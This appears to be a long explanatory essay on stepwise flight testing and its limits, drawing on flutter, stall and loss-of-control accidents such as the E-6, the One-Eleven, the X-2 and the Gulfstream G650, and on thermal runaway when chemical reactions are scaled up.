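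Engineers call the violent form explosive flutter. How violent flutter is depends on how steeply damping falls with airspeed as it passes through zero. Suppose two aircraft have wings that vibrate at 15 Hz, and both are flying 5 knots past their flutter speeds. On one, *g* falls by 0.001 per knot, so it is now −0.005. A 1 mm vibration grows to only 1.6 mm in two seconds, which gives the pilot time to slow down. On the other, *g* falls by 0.01 per knot and has reached −0.05. The same vibration would grow to about 11 cm in two seconds, though the wing might break before then.

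Kehoe doubted that the techniques of 1995 could predict a sudden drop in damping between test points in time for the crew to avoid flutter. He listed recent cases of flutter on main surfaces, including flutter of the vertical fin on the F-117 stealth fighter and the E-6, a version of the Boeing 707 built for the US Navy.

### The E-6 loses its fin twice

Whites was Boeing's test pilot on both E-6 flights and told the story years later in a talk, *The E 6 Program Taught Me the Realities of Flight Test*. The aircraft had already passed its flutter tests when Boeing found that some skin panels would not last as long as they should. Engineers wondered whether the problem had affected damping, and there was a lot of discussion about whether to repeat the tests. Whites had cleared other 707 variants and expected no trouble.

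On 16 February 1989 the tests went well until the last point of the day, at 460 knots and 15,000 feet. Whites kicked the rudder pedal to make the fin vibrate. Within about three seconds the sensor at the top of the fin had stopped transmitting, and the shaking had knocked out the radio link to the control room. The aircraft still seemed to fly normally, and the chase plane had turned back because of bad weather, so nobody could tell the crew what had happened.

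UPI (1989) reported that day that the aircraft had lost about a third of its fin and a small piece of its rudder. A company spokesman told UPI that the pilot had had no difficulty flying or landing. But Whites remembers that the aircraft would no longer hold a heading as it slowed towards landing speed, and that he had to abandon the approach and come round again faster.

Some of the company's best flutter specialists studied the data and could not find a cause. They repaired the aircraft and drew up a much more careful plan. In September, Whites went back up in clear weather, with another aircraft close behind, and increased speed in steps of Mach 0.01, roughly 6 knots. At about Mach 0.84 he had a feeling that something was changing. The crew and the control room spent about 20 minutes talking and replaying data, found nothing wrong, and went on. He accelerated to the next point and kicked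 the rudder, and the fin broke again.

It broke at a speed the aircraft had already flown safely. The difference was a kick 20 pounds stronger than before, in a manoeuvre that normally took 160 to 180 pounds of force.

The E-6 had a more powerful rudder actuator than other 707s. It could move the rudder at 65 degrees per second, compared with forty-something for the ordinary one. Boeing's later analysis found that a hard enough rudder kick made the actuator twist the fin beam it was bolted to. The twist unlocked a small tab that also drove the rudder, the rudder moved again, and the fin twisted back the other way. Whites says the fin was already on its way to breaking after one cycle. Boeing limited the actuator's force and strengthened the beam, and the Navy flew its aircraft at a reduced top speed in the meantime. Clearing the whole flight envelope took about 18 months.

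This case counts against stepwise testing more than the broken test wing does. The steps in speed were small, and the team paused to think when the pilot felt uneasy. But the danger depended on both airspeed and the strength of the kick, and the team increased only airspeed in steps. Gentler kicks left the fin's actuator firmly in place, so their readings no longer applied once a harder kick changed the structure. Even the safest-looking inference, that a speed flown without trouble last time would be safe this time, was wrong.

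Trying to recover would not have helped either. Whites says that when flutter starts, a pilot can slow down, perhaps pull up a little, and get away from the dangerous speed, but that with explosive flutter "all bets are off". He and his crew survived because the fin broke above the hinges and the rudder actuator, leaving enough tail to steer with.

### Flying past the flutter speed on purpose

More recent projects use active flutter suppression, in which a computer senses the vibration and moves the control surfaces many times a second to oppose it. If that works, the test does not have to end at the flutter speed, where damping would otherwise reach zero, and engineers can measure the aircraft both below and above that speed.

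NASA did this in 2018 and 2019 with the X-56A, an unmanned flying wing with a 28-foot span. *Flying Beyond Flutter with the X-56A Aircraft* (Schaefer, Suh and colleagues, 2023) describes 31 flights that extended its speed from 60 to 120 knots. The team raised the speed 10 knots at a time until it was within 10 knots of the forecast flutter speed, then 5 knots at a time. It required a minimum level of damping, with the control system on, before going faster. Flutter began at 111 to 114 knots, depending on how much fuel was left.

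To check that they had passed the flutter speed, the engineers knocked the control surfaces and then froze them, leaving the aircraft uncontrolled for one vibration. They gradually lengthened the freeze to three or four vibrations. At 2 knots past the flutter speed, the movement was nearing the test's safety limits by the third vibration, and they did not freeze the controls at any higher speed.

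The X-56A gives a second measurement of how early the warning comes. Its damping began to fall at about 100 knots, nearly nine tenths of the way to flutter speed and later than on the test wing. The flutter margin did better because the frequencies of the two motions that produce the flutter, pitching of the whole aircraft and bending of the wings, had been converging for some time. Its forecasts of flutter speed were far out at low speed but accurate to within 1 knot when the aircraft was 10 knots below flutter. By then, a single ordinary step in speed would have taken the aircraft almost to flutter.

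In 2023, the European project FLIPASED flew a 7-metre unmanned aircraft, the P-FLEX, beyond its flutter speed using two different controllers. *Lessons Learned from Flight Testing Active Flutter Suppression Technologies* (Bartasevicius, Teubl and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team had meant to use Lind's flutterometer, but soon dropped it because it was too hard to run on board in real time. They relied instead on a computer model, corrected with ground vibration measurements, that predicted flutter at 55 to 56 metres per second. Weights on rods behind the wingtips lowered the flutter speed to that level. In an emergency, a spring could shoot each weight forward in about an eighth of a second to raise the flutter speed.

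Switching on one of the controllers increased the damping of the critical vibration and let the aircraft fly safely at speeds where it would otherwise have fluttered. For the last flight, the team planned to confirm the flutter speed directly, with the controller off. They would accelerate to 54 metres per second, a speed the aircraft had already flown at for 90 seconds in calmer air, and then add 1 metre per second at a time until they saw flutter.

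They reached 59 and saw nothing unusual. They slowed down, switched the controller on and went up to 61. Somebody noticed only then that one of the rods was hanging loose and the other was missing.

Onboard video showed that a gust set the wings vibrating soon after the aircraft reached 54 metres per second. The first burst of vibration died away, but the second grew and damaged the mount of the left rod at 55.9 metres per second. The model's forecast had been almost exactly right. It appeared wrong because the wing, with the rod dangling, no longer had the property that made it flutter, so the aircraft flew on past its predicted limit.

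The team's flutter detector was a program that turned the wing's movements into a single number on a screen. On earlier flights the number had seldom passed 1.5, and the engineers later judged that 1.5 or 1.6 would make a sensible alarm level. On this flight it went above 2.4. The crew were watching for flutter at the speed where they expected it. But the radio link kept dropping out, the program was unfinished, and they had never learned what flutter looked like on that display, so they flew through it without recognising it.

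## Stall and loss of control: crossing a limit with a means of recovery

Stall testers have to go past the limit and recover, whereas flutter crews try to stop before they reach it. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep and the smooth flow over its upper surface breaks away. Any pilot might stall by accident, by flying too slowly or pulling up too hard, so a manufacturer has to find out what the aircraft does next and whether an ordinary pilot can recover. The manufacturer also needs an accurate stall speed, which engineers use to calculate the lowest safe speeds for takeoff.

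A stall crew needs a means of recovery on every test point, even when everything goes to plan, whereas a flutter crew has one as a precaution in case the forecast is wrong. The most important factor in stall testing is therefore how much control the pilot still has beyond the stall, which can change greatly within a few degrees of angle of attack.

A stall can also come without notice. Aviation Week's *Lessons Learned From Hawker Stall Checks* quotes US investigators describing how this happens on the Challenger 600 family of business jets. As the angle of attack rises, a bubble of separated air forms near the front edge of the wing, too small for the pilot to feel. The bubble grows and then suddenly bursts, the air separates from most of the upper surface, and the aircraft rolls uncontrollably. Pilots of such aircraft depend on artificial warnings. A stick shaker rattles the control column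 when the angle of attack reaches a preset value, and on many aircraft a stick pusher shoves the column forward if the pilot keeps increasing the angle. Both devices work only if engineers have chosen the right values.

### Building up to a stall

Test pilots start stall tests at high altitude because a stalled aircraft can lose a lot of height. In 2006, a jet of the Hawker 800 family dropped its right wing during a stall check over Nebraska and rolled several times, partly in cloud. Aviation Week reports that the pilots regained control at about 7,000 feet, after falling nearly 11,000 feet.

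The crew usually begins with the centre of gravity well forward and moves it back on later flights. A nose-heavy aircraft tends to drop its nose when the wing loses lift, which reduces the angle of attack and ends the stall. Moving the weight back weakens this tendency. Engineers give the centre of gravity's position as a fraction of the wing's average front-to-back width. On the BAC One-Eleven, a British airliner of the 1960s, the furthest forward position in stall tests was 0.15, according to the Aviation Safety Network, and one crew flew with the centre of gravity as far back as 0.38.

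Test pilots try slow stall entries before fast ones. US rules define the stall speed for an aircraft that is losing no more than one knot per second. In a faster entry, the wing goes further past the stall angle before the recovery takes effect. If a push on the column takes two seconds to work, the wing overshoots by 1 degree when the angle of attack is rising by half a degree per second, and by 6 degrees when it is rising by 3 degrees per second.

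The team agrees beforehand on the values at which the pilot will stop. During each stall the crew watches the angle of attack, often with engineers following by telemetry. In a talk published by the Flight Test Safety Committee, a pilot who flew the V-22 tiltrotor for 23 years explains that the V-22 team also stops if readings drift from the expected values, even within the limits. The reason is that a response that has begun to drift may then change very fast, which applies to stalls as well as to the structural loads the talk covers.

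The US Naval Test Pilot School's manual similarly requires testers to stop after an unexpected result until they have analyzed and explained it. The US National Transportation Safety Board quotes this rule in its accident report *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012).

If the controls cannot end a stall, the crew needs another means of recovery. Test aircraft often carry a parachute in the tail. It pulls the tail back and up, which lowers the nose. It also slows the rotation of a spin, the corkscrew descent that can follow when one wing stalls before the other. The pilot then has to release the parachute. The last resort is an escape system, which also takes time and height to use.

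### The One-Eleven's deep stall

On 22 October 1963, the first One-Eleven took off from Wisley in southern England on its 53rd test flight, with seven people on board. According to a summary of the investigation on BAAA, an online archive of aircraft accidents, the centre of gravity was at 0.38, the furthest back yet cleared. The crew climbed to 17,000 feet and completed four stalls with the flaps up, then lowered the flaps for a fifth.

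The pilot pushed the control column forward to recover. The elevators, the hinged tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose, responded at first but then floated fully up, although the pilot was pushing hard. The aircraft fell at about 180 feet per second with its nose almost level, and everyone on board died when it hit the ground.

Part of the explanation is that as a stalled wing loses lift, the aircraft starts to sink, so the air meets it from further below. This raises the angle of attack even if the nose stays where it is. At a forward speed of 200 feet per second, sinking at 20 feet per second adds almost 6 degrees. To end the stall, the nose has to drop faster than the sinking raises the angle. The investigators found that the One-Eleven's own tendency to drop its nose was too weak for this.

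The rest of the explanation is the One-Eleven's tail, which had the tailplane on top of the fin (a T-tail). This keeps the tailplane clear of the wing's wake at normal angles of attack, but at very high angles the tailplane sits in the slow, turbulent air behind the stalled wing, where the elevators have little effect. The pilot's control column moved small tabs on the elevators, not the elevators themselves, and air flowing past the tabs was supposed to push the elevators into place. In a stalled wing's wake, air coming from below could blow the elevators upwards instead.

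This state is called a deep stall. The wing has stalled, the tail can't lower the nose, and the aircraft is stable, so it stays stalled all the way down. The One-Eleven's crew tried full power, which pitched the nose up. The nose dropped when they took the power off, but the aircraft then went back to falling in a level attitude.

The crew had plenty of height and had flown the flaps-up stalls first. The means of recovery failed because the elevators stopped working at an angle of attack not far beyond the stall. Four good recoveries had shown that the elevators worked at the angles reached in those stalls, but not how much further the angle could rise before they stopped working. The danger also did not grow gradually, because the more the aircraft sank, the higher the angle became.

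An unsourced post in the forum thread *One-Eleven crashes* lists the remedies as fully powered elevators, a reshaped front edge for the wing, and a stick pusher. The pusher is meant to keep the aircraft from reaching the angle at which a deep stall begins, so that pilots don't need to recover from one. Manufacturers also began fitting tail parachutes to T-tail aircraft for test flights, because these can lower the nose without the elevators.

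But a pusher has to act early enough in every situation. During a takeoff test, a Gulfstream IV, a T-tail business jet of the 1980s, stalled before its pusher activated, and a wingtip hit the runway. The NTSB describes this incident because a very similar one later happened to another Gulfstream.

### The X-2 turns too soon

An aircraft can go out of control without stalling first. The Bell X-2 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that a bomber carried up and released. By July 1956 it had reached Mach 2.87, and the US Air Force was about to hand it over to NACA, the agency that became NASA. According to NASA, the Air Force obtained two more months to qualify another pilot, Captain Milburn Apt, and to try for Mach 3.

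Apt had never flown a rocket plane before. On 27 September the rocket burned 15 seconds longer than predicted and took him to Mach 3.2, which left him further than expected from the dry lake where he was to land. He began his turn for home while still above Mach 3, and less than 20 seconds later the X-2 was out of control.

*Coupling Dynamics in Aircraft* (Day, 1997) describes three failures, each of which led to the next. Richard Day was NACA's engineer on the project and had programmed its simulator. The sequence began with the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll an aircraft. On the X-2 they also swung the nose slightly the wrong way. The aircraft then flew a little sideways, and the sideways airflow rolled it against the pilot's command. The fin normally kept this effect small by pulling the nose back into line.

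A short calculation shows how the effect can reverse the controls. One degree of aileron produces a roll *L*ₐ and an unwanted swing of the nose *N*ₐ. Each degree of sideways flight produces a straightening force from the fin, *N*ᵦ, and an opposing roll, *L*ᵦ. Treat all four as positive sizes. The nose settles where the fin balances the swing, which is at *N*ₐ/*N*ᵦ degrees, so the pilot gets

net roll = *L*ₐ − *L*ᵦ*N*ₐ/*N*ᵦ

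Suppose *L*ₐ is 2, *N*ₐ is 1 and *L*ᵦ is 3. If the fin's effect *N*ᵦ is 3, the net roll is 1, so the ailerons work at half strength. If *N*ᵦ falls to 1.5, the net roll is zero. If it falls to 1, the net roll is −1, and the aircraft rolls left when the pilot asks for right. The fin still straightens the aircraft in all three cases, but in the last two it is too weak for the ailerons to roll the aircraft the way the pilot intends.

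The X-2's fin became less effective as speed and angle of attack increased. The aircraft was stable while flying nearly straight at Mach 3.2, but the turn raised its angle of attack to about 5 degrees. Apt applied right aileron for several seconds, but the aircraft kept rolling left.

As the roll sped up, it set off the second failure, inertia coupling. An aircraft like the X-2 has most of its mass along its fuselage. If it rolls around a line slightly off the fuselage's axis, the rotation pulls the nose and tail outwards and tends to turn the aircraft broadside. The fin and tailplane resist, but the outward pull grows with the square of the roll rate, and above a critical rate they can no longer hold the aircraft straight. Day puts the critical rate on this flight at 1.35 radians per second, or one full roll every 4.7 seconds.

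The USAF Test Pilot School's *Roll Coupling* (1989) warns that the name "inertia coupling" can mislead, because airflow matters as well as inertia. A less effective fin lowers the critical roll rate, so the turn that reversed Apt's ailerons also made the aircraft more prone to inertia coupling. The aircraft entered a supersonic spin, the third failure, about a second after passing that rate.

Apt tried twice to recover, then separated the nose of the aircraft, which served as an escape capsule. He still needed to bail out of the capsule, but according to Merlin, in *Starbuster*, he was unconscious by then and died when the capsule hit the ground.

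Engineers already knew about inertia coupling, which William Phillips of NACA had described in theory in 1948. In 1954 it killed a test pilot in an F-100A fighter, and engineers largely fixed the problem in that aircraft with a bigger fin. The same year, the NACA pilot Joe Walker rolled the X-3 research aircraft at Mach 0.92, and it swung about alarmingly. The forces were not excessive, so he went on to the next test point on the same flight, at Mach 1.05, where a similar swing produced forces of 7 g. *The Last Flight of the X-2*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, mentions that pilots had also tumbled out of control in an earlier rocket plane, the X-1A.

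Apt had flown inertia-coupling tests in the F-100A. Day's simulator had also shown that the X-2's ailerons would reverse at about Mach 3, and the X-2 pilots had practised recovering from it. They were told to keep the angle of attack low until they had slowed to Mach 2.4. Pete Everest, the previous pilot, slowed to Mach 2.2 before turning on the Mach 2.87 flight.

The programme had raised the X-2's speed in steps, but it had stopped measuring the aircraft's stability above Mach 2.4. Engineers work out stability from an aircraft's response to small, deliberate movements of the controls, and no pilot made those movements above that speed. Everest didn't try to turn at Mach 2.87, so his flight didn't show that the X-2 could. As with the E-6's rudder, the danger depended on two quantities together, in this case speed and angle of attack, and the programme had increased only speed.

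Day doubts that Apt's inexperience was to blame, because Apt flew the powered part of the flight exactly as planned. Afterwards Apt had to choose between a turn that simulator runs had shown to be dangerous and a longer glide that might leave him short of the lake. Day doesn't know whether Apt turned because he distrusted the simulator, as most pilots did, or because he was afraid of not getting back. Apt probably wouldn't have faced that choice if the rocket burn on his first flight had been shorter.

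### The SJ30-2 and the wrong warning sign

On 26 April 2003, a Sino Swearingen SJ30-2, a small business jet, crashed in Texas during a flutter test, although the flutter readings were good (NTSB account, reproduced on accidents.app). The team had finished testing up to Mach 0.83, the highest speed at which customers would fly, and was working up to Mach 0.90 in shallow dives. At each test point, the pilot knocked the controls and engineers in a van on the ground checked the damping.

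At Mach 0.884 the vibrations were "well damped", and the engineers cleared the pilot to go to Mach 0.894. The pilot replied that the aircraft was rolling to the right and he couldn't stop it. It rolled about seven times in 49 seconds. The pilot of an aircraft flying alongside told him to get out, but he answered that the g-forces were too strong.

The manufacturer had calculated that the jet would keep its lateral stability (its tendency to resist rolling to one side) up to Mach 0.90, but had not checked this in a high-speed wind tunnel. When it did so after the accident, the results were very different.

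| Mach number | What the team did | What the wind tunnel later showed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | Completed the first phase of flutter tests | Lateral stability is lost above this speed |
| 0.844 and 0.864 | Flew these test points the day before the accident | Ailerons lose effectiveness above 0.86 |
| 0.874 and 0.884 | Flew these test points on the last flight | Air has separated from both sides of the ailerons by 0.88 |

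The successful first phase had therefore ended almost exactly where the danger began. Later steps of Mach 0.01 or 0.02 looked cautious relative to a limit of Mach 0.90, but the real aircraft had no margin left.

The jet had shown signs of trouble, though not in the flutter readings. It was known to roll right as it sped up. To counter this, the company had modified the ailerons and added a small strip to the right wing, and it had decided that tests could continue if the pilot needed to hold the wheel with a small force. On the day before the accident, the jet suddenly rolled left, and the pilot felt a rumble. The flutter consultant thought ordinary high-speed buffeting might explain the rumble, and the team put an observer in the accompanying aircraft to look for mechanical faults. One engineer remembered the pilot reporting on the last flight, before the controls were knocked at Mach 0.884,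 that he had used all his aileron trim and couldn't let go of the wheel. Other witnesses remembered the words or the timing differently.

The amount of aileron the pilot needed to stay level was a better warning of this danger than damping, but the team treated it as an inconvenience during a flutter test. The V-22 team guards against this mistake by having specialists in handling and flight controls watch even its structural tests, because nobody can be sure in advance which problem will appear.

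The pilot was to recover by slowing down, and he had recovered from the previous day's roll. This time the jet kept accelerating, and the NTSB could not determine whether he could have slowed it in time. He responded as a pilot naturally would, raising the nose and using left rudder against the roll. Wind tunnel tests later showed that raising the nose reduced stability further and that rudder could make matters worse. The company changed the ailerons and wing surface on its next test aircraft, which passed.

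### Gulfstream's unexplained wing drops

Gulfstream had already collected the flight measurements it needed before its G650 crashed at Roswell, New Mexico, on 2 April 2011. The crew was practising takeoffs with the right engine at idle. As the jet left the ground, its right wing stalled and dropped, and the wingtip hit the runway. The aircraft slid into a concrete structure and caught fire. The two pilots and two flight test engineers survived the impact, but smoke and fire killed them before they could get out.

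Close to the ground, a wing produces more lift at a given angle of attack but stalls at a smaller one, so Gulfstream subtracted an allowance from the stall angle it had measured at altitude. It first used 2 degrees, based on wind-tunnel tests and earlier aircraft. Shortly before the accident, the lead test engineer cut the allowance to about 1.6 degrees after misinterpreting some takeoff data. The right wing had already stalled twice on takeoff before the accident. Calculations afterward put the true figure at about 3 degrees.

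| Flight | Predicted stall angle near the ground | Angle at which the wing stalled |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2010 | 12.2° | 11.6° |
| 14 March 2011 | 12.2° | 11.0° |
| 2 April 2011 | 13.1° | 11.2° |

The prediction went up after two stalls that should have lowered it. About half a degree of the increase came from a different flap setting, and the rest from the smaller allowance.

Gulfstream had set the stick shaker to activate at 12.3 degrees. That was 0.8 degrees below the predicted stall but 1.1 degrees above the actual stall, so the shaker started 1.7 seconds after the wing stalled and about half a second before the wingtip touched the runway. In March, engineers had raised the setting from the equivalent of 11.6 degrees because the shaker kept going off and spoiling tests. Even the old setting would have been too high to warn the pilots before the stall on the last flight.

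In November, the right wing dropped by 8 degrees just after takeoff. The team decided that the pilot had raised the nose too far and repeated the test straight away. In March, the wing dropped by 8 degrees again, and the pilots concluded while still in the cockpit that they had stalled. The lead test engineer worried about this too. But he and the senior test pilot knew that the angle of attack had reached only 11.5 degrees, and they didn't expect a stall before 13. They therefore ruled out a stall, even though the wing drop was evidence that the predicted stall angle was wrong. They instead blamed sideways motion, made worse because a system that damps it was switched off.

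Under the Naval Test Pilot School's rule, testing would have stopped in November. The NTSB found that data from the two wing drops were enough to work out the true stall angle. Gulfstream had investigated similar events on its two previous models. Its chief test pilot suggested that those events had received more attention because the FAA was taking part in the flights. They had also ended in a wingtip strike and a hard landing, whereas the G650's wing had come back up both times without touching anything. T2 Laboratories, a chemical company, also carried on after early batches overheated without doing any damage.

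The takeoff tests were meanwhile bringing the crew closer to a stall. Gulfstream had promised customers that the G650 could take off from a 6,000-foot runway, so the aircraft needed to climb away at a low speed. Gulfstream's engineers had calculated target speeds for a height of 35 feet, but a wrong assumption made them too low to achieve. All 11 completed takeoffs on the day of the accident exceeded the targets by 4 to 12 knots. To reduce the excess speed, the pilot kept shortening the pause between lifting the nose to 9 degrees and raising it further.

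The NTSB calls the test runs an "iterative trial-and-error approach", though from outside they might have looked like a careful build-up, since many went only slightly further than the ones before. The crew judged each run by how close it came to the target speed, and nobody questioned whether the technique was safe. Two runs before the accident, the nose reached 11 degrees just after takeoff and paused there for about a second, which probably prevented a stall. An engineer on the ground remarked that the pitch was a little high, and the pilot explained why. On the accident run, the nose rose past 9 degrees without pausing.

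The team did have a stopping limit. At the briefing the day before, the lead test engineer had told the crew to abandon a takeoff if the nose reached 11 degrees. But the nose always had to go higher than that during the climb, and he didn't say when the limit stopped applying. Pilots and engineers at Gulfstream understood the limit differently, and it wasn't on the test cards.

There was no means of recovery either. A stall at 17,000 feet leaves time to try several ways to recover, but this one began on the runway. Gulfstream had classed the test as high risk, yet its hazard analysis didn't include a stall at low altitude. The stall forecast deserves only part of the blame, because the NTSB points out that with the right target speeds, the crew could have flown the tests safely without knowing the exact stall angle near the ground. They would not have needed to go near that angle.

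The NTSB also blamed an aggressive schedule. One director told investigators that managers avoided extending it because people would slow down. Two days before the crash, the FAA had written that the pace was unrealistic. Gulfstream accepted full responsibility for the accident but denied that schedule pressure had contributed. But it conceded that an "ambitious" schedule might have made people reluctant to challenge assumptions or point out odd behaviour. The company later repeated the takeoff tests successfully, and the FAA certified the G650 in September 2012.

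### Stall checks after maintenance

Some pilots have to stall an aircraft long after its makers have finished testing it. On certain Hawker jets, mechanics sometimes remove the ice-protection panels along the front of the wing. If they refit a panel a few hundredths of an inch out of place, or leave a ridge of sealant, the wing may stall early. The manufacturer therefore requires pilots to stall the jet on a test flight before it returns to service.

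On 16 October 2025, a Hawker 800XP crashed in Michigan during one of these flights, killing all three people on board. Aviation Week reports that the maintenance company had given the operator a list of experienced test pilots for hire. The operator couldn't arrange a flight with one, so its regular crew did the check. They levelled off at about 15,000 feet, and a few minutes later one of them said over the radio that they were in a stall and recovering. Two pilots had died during a similar check in Utah in February 2024.

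This is a stall test without most of the build-up. Nobody has measured how that wing behaves since its repair, and the crew may never have experienced a violent stall. The stick shaker is set for a wing in good condition. In the 2006 Nebraska case, the pilots had calculated that it would activate at 115 knots, but the right wing stalled at about 126. The Hawker 900XP's operating manual says that the jet gives no natural stall warning, so pilots of a badly fitted wing may get no warning at all.

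The NTSB issued urgent recommendations on 2 January 2026, before it had finished investigating the Michigan crash. It asked the manufacturer, Textron Aviation, to define the training and experience that pilots need for these flights, and to write a test plan that describes unacceptable stalls and how to recover from them. Under the existing manual, pilots needed only to have prior experience of stalls in a Hawker and to be ready for the aircraft to behave badly. Pilots with more training and experience would be more likely to recover, but they would still have no warning that a particular wing was about to stall early.

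### Counting flight-test accidents

The available figures don't show how often flight tests end in disaster. Hashii and Thompson's sample of 26 serious accidents is useful for comparing causes, but it gives no accident rate because it doesn't include the number of test flights. Aerospace Testing International calls testing accidents "numerous" and names human factors as the most worrying trend, but gives no total. The Air Force Test Center cites NTSB data showing that experimental and amateur-built aircraft have a disproportionate share of fatal accidents, and that their first 50 hours are especially dangerous. Many of those aircraft never go through a professional test programme, so their record is weak evidence of how well such a programme works.

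Even a proper accident rate would be a poor measure of stepwise testing. Some programmes have easy aircraft and would have been safe with less care. Others stop in time because of a reading, as the KC-135 team did, but an accident table doesn't record that success. It also leaves out near misses. Gulfstream had no formal system for reporting events like the G650's wing drops, and several senior managers hadn't heard of the wing drops before the crash.

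Written lessons don't always reach the next crew, either. In *Lessons Learned*, published in a newsletter edited by Jones (2020), US Air Force test pilots Tucker Hamilton and Chris Taylor compare reports on high-speed tests of the F-15 fighter from 1993, 2006 and 2013. The recommendations were nearly the same each time. Hamilton had flown such tests in 2013 and found the earlier reports only afterwards, while preparing a talk about what his team had learned.

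## Why a reaction that is safe in a flask can run away in a tank

A runaway reaction reinforces itself, much as flutter does. The mixture produces heat faster than its vessel can lose it, and the rising temperature speeds up the reaction. Moving to a bigger vessel can be enough to cause this. The chemicals behave the same way in a tank as in a flask, but the tank loses much less heat per litre of mixture.

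### The heat balance

At a given temperature, twice as much mixture produces twice as much heat. Production also rises steeply with temperature. HSE's *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway* (2014), a leaflet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives the rule of thumb that a reaction doubles its rate with every 10 °C. ESCIS's *Thermal Process Safety* (1993), a handbook from the Swiss chemical industry's safety commission, puts the increase at two to three times. The underlying law is the Arrhenius equation. If each litre of mixture produces *q*₀ watts at temperature *T*₀, then *V* litres at temperature *T* produce

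heat produced = *V* *q*₀ exp[(*E*/*R*)(1/*T*₀ − 1/*T*)]

Temperatures here are in kelvin, *R* is the gas constant, and *E*, the activation energy, sets how strongly the reaction responds to temperature.

Heat leaves mainly through the wall. Most production reactors have a jacket, a hollow shell through which coolant flows. If the wall has area *A* and the coolant is at temperature *T*c, then

heat removed = *kA*(*T* − *T*c)

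where *k* measures how easily heat passes through the wall and the thin layers of liquid on either side of it.

Suppose a mixture is 10 °C warmer than its coolant, and the reaction produces heat as fast as the coolant removes it. If the mixture warms by another 10 °C, heat removal doubles and heat production roughly doubles too. A further 10 °C increases removal by only half but doubles production again. The gap keeps widening as the temperature rises.

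### Semenov's diagram

The Soviet chemist Nikolai Semenov worked out when a reaction runs away, and engineers still use his diagram. It plots the rates of heat production and heat removal against temperature. Removal is a straight line that starts from zero at the coolant's temperature, and production is a curve that starts low and bends upwards. If the cooling is good, the line is steep and crosses the curve twice.

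The lower crossing is stable because a mixture slightly warmer than the temperature there loses more heat than it produces and cools back down, while a slightly cooler one warms back up. The upper crossing is an unstable balance, because a slightly warmer mixture produces more heat than it loses and keeps getting hotter. Worse cooling makes the line less steep, which brings the crossings together until the line only touches the curve. With any less cooling, the mixture has no steady temperature.

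Where they touch, the line and the curve have the same height and the same slope. The curve's slope is its height times *E*/*RT*², and the line's slope is its height divided by (*T* − *T*c). The two are therefore equal when

*T* − *T*c = *RT*²/*E*

By Semenov's criterion, a mixture can hold a stable temperature on its own only if it is less than about 14 °C hotter than its coolant for a reaction that doubles its rate every 10 °C, or less than about 9 °C hotter for one that triples it. Gustin (2002) considers Semenov's theory a good representation of a stirred reactor, where the temperature is much the same throughout. The theory ignores that a reaction uses up its ingredients, so it can be too pessimistic about reactions that release little heat in total.

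Companies often exceed the limit on purpose. ESCIS explains that reactions at the stable crossing are generally very slow, so plants run at the unstable one for economic reasons. A control system holds the temperature there by adjusting the jacket or the feed. This works until the cooling fails or reaches its full capacity.

### From 1 litre to 10,000

If an engineer doubles every dimension of a vessel, its wall area goes up four times and its volume eight times, so each litre has half as much wall. In general, for vessels of the same shape and length *L*,

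*A*/*V* ∝ *L*²/*L*³ = 1/*L* ∝ 1/*V*^(1/3)

Going from 1 litre to 10,000 litres divides the wall area per litre by the cube root of 10,000, which is about 21.5.

Real vessels are not exact scale copies. Laird (2010), in *How To Minimise*, compares a half-litre laboratory reactor with 0.02 square metres of heat-transfer area to a 3,800-litre production vessel with 10.7. The laboratory reactor has 0.04 square metres per litre and the production vessel has 0.0028, a factor of about 14. (Laird's article gives 7, an arithmetic slip.) The cube-root rule predicts about 20.

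Suppose a reaction produces 5 watts per litre at 20 °C and its rate doubles with every 10 °C rise. A one-litre flask has about 0.05 square metres of wall, *k* is 300 watts per square metre per degree, and the coolant is water at 20 °C. We can calculate both crossings for larger vessels of the same shape if we ignore the consumption of ingredients.

| Volume | Temperature at which the mixture settles | Temperature above which it runs away |
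|---|---|---|
| 1 litre | 20.3 °C | 99 °C |
| 1,000 litres | 24.6 °C | 53 °C |
| 3,000 litres | 28.9 °C | 42 °C |
| 4,000 litres | 33.3 °C | 36 °C |
| 4,100 litres | none | runs away from 20 °C |

A chemist who could increase the volume in small steps would see a warning, because the mixture settles at a higher temperature each time. The chemist could also calculate the dangerous temperature from theory in advance, and it is about 34 °C. But the margin below that temperature shrinks quickly towards the end and disappears over the last 100 litres. A chemist who goes straight from the flask to a 10,000-litre tank sees only the first row of the table, where the temperature rise is a third of a degree.

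Suppose the company wants to run the reaction at 40 °C, where it produces 20 watts per litre. In the flask, a water bath only 1.3 °C cooler than the mixture carries the heat away, and the chemist may never notice it. The 10,000-litre tank produces 200 kilowatts. With water at 20 °C in the jacket, its 23 square metres of wall can remove about 139 kilowatts. The remaining 61 kilowatts would heat a typical organic mixture by about 11 °C in the first hour. At 50 °C, the tank would produce 400 kilowatts and lose only 209.

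Colder water, at about 11 °C, would remove heat as fast as the reaction produces it at 40 °C. But the mixture would then be 29 °C hotter than its coolant, twice the difference Semenov's criterion allows, and would depend on the control system to stay at 40 °C.

How hot a runaway gets depends on how much energy the mixture can release. ESCIS gives 100 kilojoules per kilogram as typical of an industrial reaction, enough to warm an organic mixture by about 50 °C if no heat escapes. A violent decomposition, in which the chemicals break down, can release 2,000 kilojoules per kilogram, enough for a rise of about 1,000 °C. The main danger of the first 50 °C rise can therefore be that it sets off a decomposition that was too slow to matter at the intended temperature.

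### Heat that small vessels hide

Even without a jacket, a small vessel loses heat quickly to the surrounding air. Wright and Rogers, in *Adiabatic Dewar Calorimeter*, report that a full 91-litre reactor at the chemical company ICI, left to cool by itself, lost about 0.14 watts per litre for each degree it was above its surroundings. Two measurements at 12,740 litres gave 0.013 and 0.019. The loss fell by more than the cube-root rule predicts, probably in part because the larger vessels had thicker insulation.

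A small test tube loses about 5 watts per litre for each degree it is warmer than the room. If its contents give off 1 watt per litre, they become 0.2 °C warmer than the room. The 12,740-litre vessels would have to be more than 50 °C warmer than the room to lose heat at that rate, and the reaction would have sped up long before they got that hot.

Vacuum-insulated flasks reduce the problem but don't remove it. Some British waste companies mixed samples of chemical waste in these flasks and treated a rise of 6 to 10 °C within ten minutes as a sign of danger. Véchot and Hare (2008), in *Dewar Scale-up for Reactive Chemical Waste Handling*, found that a one-litre steel flask lost over ten times as much heat per kilogram as they calculated for tanks of 40 and 112 cubic metres. The test could still detect a fast, energetic reaction but could miss one that was weak or slow to start. Leaving the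 lid off increased the flask's heat loss about fivefold.

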